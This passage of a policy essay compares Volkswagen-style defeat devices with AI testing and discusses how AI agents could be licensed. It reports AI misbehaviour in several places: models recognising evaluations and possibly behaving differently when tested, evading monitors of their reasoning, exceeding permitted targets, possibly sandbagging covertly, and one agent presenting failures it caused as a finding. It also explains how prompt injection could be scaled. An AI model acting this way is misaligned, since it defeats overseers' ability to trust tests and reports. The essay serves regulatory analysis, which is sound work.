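Some of the practices in the table don't require dishonesty. Norway's scientists did not choose gravel to improve the M85's results, and Tesla's classification is lawful. The table includes such practices because they affect the evidence in the same way dishonest ones do.

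An authority can counter tuning by keeping its scenarios secret or drawing them at random. A new speed schedule would have caught Volkswagen's early software, because the car would have strayed outside every stored limit and begun to pollute on the rollers. It might not have caught the later software, because one profile was loose enough to fit ten different test schedules and used the steering wheel as a further check. A car on rollers could therefore have stayed clean on many schedules its makers had never seen. Randomisation has to cover every cue the software might use, including ones the tester hasn't thought of.

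ICCT (2019) lists suspected devices in European diesels that responded to different cues, weakening emission controls at air temperatures around 12°C, when the engine reached a certain temperature, or after a certain time or distance since starting. According to ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU*, three government programmes did nearly all their road tests in winter, so they couldn't tell a device triggered by cold weather from one triggered by something else.

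Europe added a road test to vehicle approval in 2017. In a later review of diesels built before then, the ICCT found "suspicious" emissions in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. This is strong evidence that relying on a laboratory test alone encourages gaming. It is weaker evidence of how well the road test works, because the review left out the cars that had to pass it.

An authority testing a driverless car could publish the range of each variable but hide the values it will use. The maker would know that a pedestrian may step out at any speed up to a run, in any clothing, by day or night, but not which twenty combinations the car will face. A maker that prepares for the whole range is doing what the authority wants.

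Safeguards against leaked tests don't stop applicants from logging easy miles on real roads. California already requires test miles throughout the operational design domain. A stricter rule would count encounters, such as left turns across traffic at night or stopped school buses, instead of miles, and let someone other than the applicant pick the routes. The West Virginia study supports such a rule. Its routes included a motorway, three city centres and a mountain road, and the Passat would have looked clean on a well-chosen stretch of the motorway.

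An applicant allowed to retry a test enough times will probably pass by luck. An analysis plan filed in advance guards against this by fixing the number of attempts, the stopping rule and the treatment of missing data. An outside firm can also lock the software before testing, as one did for the IDx-DR trial.

A company can run a thousand simulated tests overnight and submit the best, and the authority can't learn about unreported attempts from a test plan. The authority therefore needs to run the deciding test itself, once, on scenarios the company has not seen. The company's private tests then do no harm and may even improve the product.

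An applicant can avoid testing altogether by giving its system a label that exempts it. Boeing's choice of hazard rating for MCAS was a subtler example. To prevent this, the authority has to classify systems by what they do or what their makers intend, as California's 2026 rules partly allow. There is little evidence that regulators will use this power against a large company, and the California definition is less than a year old.

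### Recorders, fines and insiders

Withholding evidence is the only kind of gaming that the applicant must actively keep up, so a regulator has more ways to stop it. The most direct is a tamper-resistant data recorder that digitally signs each record and sends a copy to the authority, so that the company can't alter the record, though it can still dispute what happened. The recorder must also keep running after a collision, as the Cruise case showed.

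Fines have a poor record of deterring cheating. Contag and colleagues say regulators rely on heavy penalties because a laboratory test is almost certain to miss software designed to cheat it. A company that expects to gain $1 billion from cheating, and puts its chance of getting caught at one in ten, loses on average only if the penalty exceeds $10 billion. The $83 million settlement of 1998 was far smaller, and Volkswagen was selling rigged cars about a decade later. The $14.7 billion judgment against Volkswagen may deter the next carmaker, but a penalty for false statements works only if someone eventually detects the falsehood.

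Whistleblower protection could raise the odds of detection, because a scheme of this size involves many people. Contag and colleagues found potential defeat devices in 406 of the 926 software versions they searched, spanning eight years. They also found strong evidence that Bosch wrote the code and Volkswagen enabled it. Engineers at two companies could therefore have noticed, yet the measurements that exposed the scheme came from a university. Legal protection removes the threat of dismissal, but an engineer who adjusts the "acoustic condition" can report it only after realising what it is for. Contag and colleagues obtained the documents that describe it from websites for car enthusiasts. A regulator with the right staff could have demanded them from the manufacturer.

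### The people who help driverless cars

When a driverless car encounters a confusing situation, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, it can request help from a human remote assistant. The assistant looks at the car's camera images and answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a route. At most companies, the assistant doesn't steer or brake, and the automated driving system determines how to carry out the advice.

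In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about these assistants to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), found that none of the seven companies would say how often the assistants intervene. The companies called the figure confidential business information, according to Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say How Often Their “Self‑Driving” Cars Actually Need*, though Waymo said improvements had "materially reduced" the number of requests.

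Tesla and Waymo have disclosed some details of how they organise remote assistance. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that at Waymo, only a US team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one.

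Communication delays varied too. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American assistants and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility's average was 100 to 140 milliseconds, but its worst case was 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. A delay matters little if the car is stopped while it waits for an answer, but it matters a great deal if the car is moving. At 25 mph, a car travels almost three metres in 250 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice.

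Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Even if the assistants never paused, they could give each car an average of only 84 seconds of attention per hour, so they can't be driving the fleet remotely. But 84 seconds is enough for eight ten-second answers, and each active car could get more time if part of the fleet were parked. The staffing figure therefore doesn't show whether the cars request help every few minutes or almost never.

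The companies' best defence is that the remote help isn't deceptive. Regulators know about it, California requires a description of it in the safety case, and passengers care whether they arrive safely, not whether a person helped the car. All seven companies also told Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

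The missing count matters because a crash rate measures the car and its assistants together. Suppose a fleet has four crashes in a million miles, and its assistants answer 20,000 requests over the same distance. If one answer in a thousand prevented a crash, the software alone would have had 24 crashes, six times as many. The fleet may still deserve its permit, but only with that many assistants and a working network. If a power cut made 3,000 cars request help at once, and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants would need more than 20 minutes to answer them all.

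A rule could require companies to count how often their cars request human help. This would take little extra work, since every request crosses a network and leaves a time stamp. For each thousand miles, a company could report the number of requests, the seconds of human attention, and how often the assistant confirmed the car's plan, changed it or drove the car. The authority could then choose a random sample of requests and have the company replay them in simulation without the assistant's answer, to estimate how many would have ended in a crash or a blocked street. In track tests, the authority could cut the connection without warning to see whether the car stops somewhere safe.

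The rule should limit harm rather than the number of requests for human help, and it should tie the permit to the staffing level at which the company collected its evidence. A maximum number of requests would reward companies whose cars guess when they should request help. California's disengagement reports showed the problems that arise when companies compete on such a figure.

### AI models that recognise a test

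A large AI model can work out from the situation that it is being tested, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to tell their software what a test looks like. Developers have measured this ability repeatedly since 2025. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when researchers were testing it and told them so. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, the technical report that a developer publishes with a new model.

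Recognising a test isn't cheating. A conscientious driver knows when an examiner is in the car and may drive just as well the next day. But when a model can recognise tests, a good score no longer shows whether it always behaves well or only when it suspects it is being tested.

In 2026, OpenAI reported results from a test it built to see whether a model given a hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In a clarification added six days after publication, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and tells readers to weigh the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model has noticed a test. Apollo Research,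 a safety laboratory, said that because the model showed such awareness so often, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way. The publication Transformer quotes both this statement and OpenAI's admission that it would probably not catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that equal scores on increasingly misleading tests mean developers are losing ground. That is plausible, though nobody can confirm it from the scores.

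If a model completes 3,000 tests without a failure, the zero-failure bound is one failure in 1,000. But if it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 300 are informative about ordinary use, and the bound rises to one in 100. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. The tester usually can't tell which case applies, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

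### Which defences survive

The table compares how well the main defences work against a system that behaves differently when it detects a test, whether or not anyone designed it to.

| Defence | Against a system that behaves differently when tested |
|---|---|
| Fixed analysis plan | Fails, because the plan honestly measures test behaviour |
| Independent testers | Fail if they repeat the standard test |
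| Undisclosed or random scenarios | Help only if no cue reveals that it is a test |
| Penalties and whistleblowers | Help only if somebody knows about the difference |
| Tamper-resistant recorders | Help if they run during ordinary use |
| Checks on systems in use | Work best, but only after release |

Independent testing alone would not have caught Volkswagen. California's laboratory had no stake in the result, but it still measured low emissions because it used the standard test schedule. The university found the high emissions by testing the cars outside the conditions the software was written to detect.

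That is harder with an AI model, which may detect an implausible story, a tidy set of files or a task that nobody would really assign. Testers can remove some of these cues by building scenarios from records of real use, but a more capable model may detect others.

Penalties deter much less when the developer doesn't know that its model behaves differently in tests than in use. Volkswagen's managers could have stopped a deception that their own engineers maintained. But if a model's behaviour shifts as a by-product of training, everyone who signs the application may believe it is accurate. Liability that doesn't depend on intent would at least give the developer a reason to check for such a shift. Employees can still report what they know, such as signs that a model recognised the tests an application relies on.

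Reading the program worked well against Volkswagen. Contag and colleagues identified the variable, the stored distances and the 20-degree limit, and wrote a tool that searched for the same code elsewhere. But a neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, so there is no line of code for a reviewer to find and delete.

An authority can compare a system's test results with its performance in ordinary use without knowing what causes any difference. If a system fails none of 3,000 tests but fails 30 of 3,000 comparable tasks in use, the gap is evidence that the test was unrepresentative, and the authority could suspend approval without proving that anyone meant to deceive it. The comparison requires a random sample of real tasks, and the system must not be able to tell which tasks are in the sample.

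The comparison requires enough failures to count, and those failures harm people outside the laboratory. Excess emissions from a few thousand cars do limited harm before somebody measures them. Where a single failure could kill many people, an authority can't wait for the comparison and needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the system working properly, such as a separate brake that works whatever the software does.

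## Whether general-purpose AI agents could be licensed this way

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update a company's customer records, organise a calendar and install software. An agent is an AI system that takes actions like these instead of only answering questions. A law could require a person to approve an agent's actions until the agent passed a performance threshold, and then let it act alone.

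To license general-purpose agents this way, a legislature would first have to prohibit their unlicensed use, because people can generally let software send their email or pay their bills without asking an authority, and many do so every day. Existing laws of this kind cover activities that already need a licence or permit, such as driving and prescribing. Utah's prescription pilots apply this approach to one task.

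### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed a certificate that limits how independently an agent may act. The paper defines five levels of independence by the role left to the user. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, the levels might work like this.

| Level | User's role | What the invoice agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Fills in a payment form when the user asks |
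| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the invoices with the user, who can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and makes the payments, asking for the user's advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or a payment is important |
| 5 | Observer | Pays everything, while the user can only read the log or switch it off |

A government agency, a nonprofit or a company would issue the certificates. The developer would supply a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, modelled on a safety case, that the agent operates at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would check this with private tests. The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, which together resemble an operational design domain. If the developer gave the invoice agent a tool for editing the supplier database, it would have to renew the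 certificate, though the issuer could speed up minor renewals.

A certificate of this kind limits an agent's independence but doesn't show that the agent does its job well. An agent could hold a level 4 certificate because it always asks for approval before making large payments, and still pay the wrong supplier.

Feng and colleagues propose a test that comes closer to a performance threshold. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen level, T, a user helps a little more in each round until the agent reaches T. The evaluator then assigns the autonomy level that matches the least help the agent needed. A law could require an agent to reach T alone before it may work alone, but Feng and colleagues don't propose a value for T.

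Researchers haven't settled on one scale of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists separate schemes based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that without a standard scale, governments may apply the same rules to very different agents, needlessly obstructing some and overlooking dangers in others.

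### Success half the time

The evaluation nonprofit METR publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do alone. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks that the model would complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

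An agent that fails half its tasks is a poor candidate for a licence to do them unsupervised. METR also calculates 80% horizons. It doesn't calculate 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A rough calculation suggests how much shorter the horizon becomes as the required reliability rises. METR fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of success on a task of length t are

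(h / t)ᵏ

Here h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, k is about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then have a 99% horizon of eight minutes and a 99.99% horizon of two seconds.

The two-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the curve is a poor guide to reliability so far from the data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, a pattern that a simple logistic curve doesn't capture.

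A time horizon also measures the wrong kind of failure for a licence, because it is based on whether an agent completes tasks rather than whether it causes harm. An agent that gives up on a spreadsheet and reports the problem has failed the task but harmed nobody. One that completes the spreadsheet but also emails it to a competitor might pass. A licensing authority would need to count harmful actions separately.

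Real work is harder than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with extrapolations from METR's chart. The extrapolated 80% horizon for September was 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work inside OpenAI. Part of the gap may come from real tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam considers.

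The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand against that standard.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye explain that only a score of 100% would make a task fit to automate, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job unsupervised. They report that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output in their October round. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell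 and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so it shows how agents fail better than it shows how often they fail.

### Thirty thousand faultless tasks

Suppose a law required fewer than one serious failure in 10,000 tasks. This isn't especially strict, since an agent that did 100 tasks a day could still fail seriously about once every 100 days. By the zero-failure bound, the applicant would need to run about 30,000 tasks without a serious failure to show that the agent met the requirement.

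The computing time is manageable. GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use on which it scores 72.6%. A hundred copies working in parallel could attempt 30,000 such tasks in just over eight days. But one person checking the results at ten minutes each would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

The tasks must also differ from one another, because repeating the same task often adds little information. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If an agent completed all 228 of the tasks Fithian analysed without a serious failure, however many times it repeated them, the upper bound on its rate of serious failure on new tasks of the same kind would be about 1.3%, which is 130 times the limit.

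Someone would have to write thousands of realistic tasks and keep them secret, and models may not yet be much help in writing them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A developer may replace a model before the tests on it are complete. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide partly because METR had few tasks that long. The leading models in Epoch's October results were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and both had successors by the time Epoch published its next results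 in November. An authority would have to repeat the tests on each successor or find good reasons to believe it was no worse.

### Open domains, missing baselines and hostile inputs

A robotaxi permit can specify streets, hours and weather. An agent with a web browser and a payment card could encounter almost any website, and the sites change without the developer's involvement. Its permissions can also be more dangerous together than separately. For example, an agent that can read email and run code could run a program that a stranger sent.

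There is no agreed human baseline either. Police forces count road deaths, but few employers count how often their staff email the wrong client or pay a fraudulent invoice. METR measures how long its human testers take to complete tasks, not how often they make harmful mistakes. The testers have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire could do in two hours.

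Even as a measure of difficulty, the times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more certain than the length of any particular horizon, but a licence would depend on that length.

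Hostile inputs are probably the hardest problem. An attacker can hide instructions for an agent in an email or a web page, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose an agent resists all but one in 10,000 such messages. An attacker with access to the same agent could privately try 10,000 different messages, with about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and then send it to every user. The agent could then fail for nearly all of them, whatever its test results. Test results are also weaker evidence when a model can recognise that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in real use.

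### Narrow licences, spending limits and staged supervision

An authority could avoid some of these problems by licensing particular uses instead of whole agents. A licence to pay invoices that match a purchase order would have a clear domain, and the company's past payment errors could serve as a baseline. Epoch has informally done something similar. It removed basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that work. That success rate is good enough for charts that someone will look at before publication, but would be much too low for payments.

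Another approach is to limit the harm a failure can do. Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, which depends partly on its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator can run unattended all day with little risk. Similarly, a bank could cap an agent's spending at £50 a day, whatever the agent tried to do.

Limits of this kind reduce the testing needed. If the worst failure costs £50 instead of £500, a failure rate of one in 1,000 gives the same expected loss as one in 10,000 did before, so 3,000 faultless trials are enough instead of 30,000. But an attack that worked on a million agents could still take £50 million in a day, so the authority would also need a way to stop all the agents quickly. Spending limits also don't protect against non-financial harms, such as the leak of a medical record.

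Supervision could also loosen in stages, as in Utah, with an agent moving from level 4 to level 5 as evidence accumulates. Agents can collect this evidence faster than robotaxis because many customers can use the same model at once. A company that approves 200 payments a day would take 150 days to collect 30,000 results, but 100 such companies could collect them in a day and a half.

The approvals are useful evidence only if people check the payments properly. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping". They also worry that misaligned agents, which pursue goals contrary to their users', could persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions. Reviewers could judge a random sample blind, as with Utah's prescriptions. With checks like these, licensing seems feasible for narrow tasks whose mistakes do little harm or can be reversed, though this falls far short of a general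 licence to act.

### Thresholds that bring restrictions

Existing rules for the most capable models mostly use performance thresholds to trigger restrictions rather than to permit autonomous operation. Feng and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in their 2024 safety frameworks, treated a model's ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as AI research, as a threshold for risk. If an agent could finish a long research project without help, that would support a licence application but could also trigger restrictions under a safety framework.

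Performance thresholds and capability thresholds are compatible, since the first concern how often a system goes wrong and the second concern how much harm it could do if it went wrong or someone misused it. But they create opposite temptations, because an applicant for a licence wants a high score and a developer trying to avoid restrictions wants a low one.

A threshold for taking precautions can rest on different evidence from a threshold for licensing. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Acting on a forecast makes sense for a precaution, but an authority shouldn't license an agent because its successor will probably be reliable.

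Outsiders may be unable to check either kind of decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. A licensing authority might face the same demand for secrecy, and the public would then have to trust the authority's reading of the evidence.

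### The American pre-release framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July.

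Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. It reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October 2026, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

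The United States has officials who judge models and a way to withdraw them, but no published threshold. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the June withdrawal because it followed no formal testing process or agreed thresholds. A developer therefore can't know what evidence would satisfy the government. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, says the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without existing statutory authority or a new law.

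If Congress wrote such a law, it would have to decide which models need review. The amount of computing used in training is easy to measure, but Tech Policy Press points out that developers can stay below a computing limit or improve a model after training. It recommends using the limit only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for later changes and incident reports. Conner wants Congress to add mandatory disclosure and a right to challenge restrictions in court.

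Even with those changes, the law would control a model's release but not whether it operates autonomously afterward. One customer might use the model to draft emails for approval, while another might let it send thousands without review. A performance threshold for agents would have to distinguish between those two uses.
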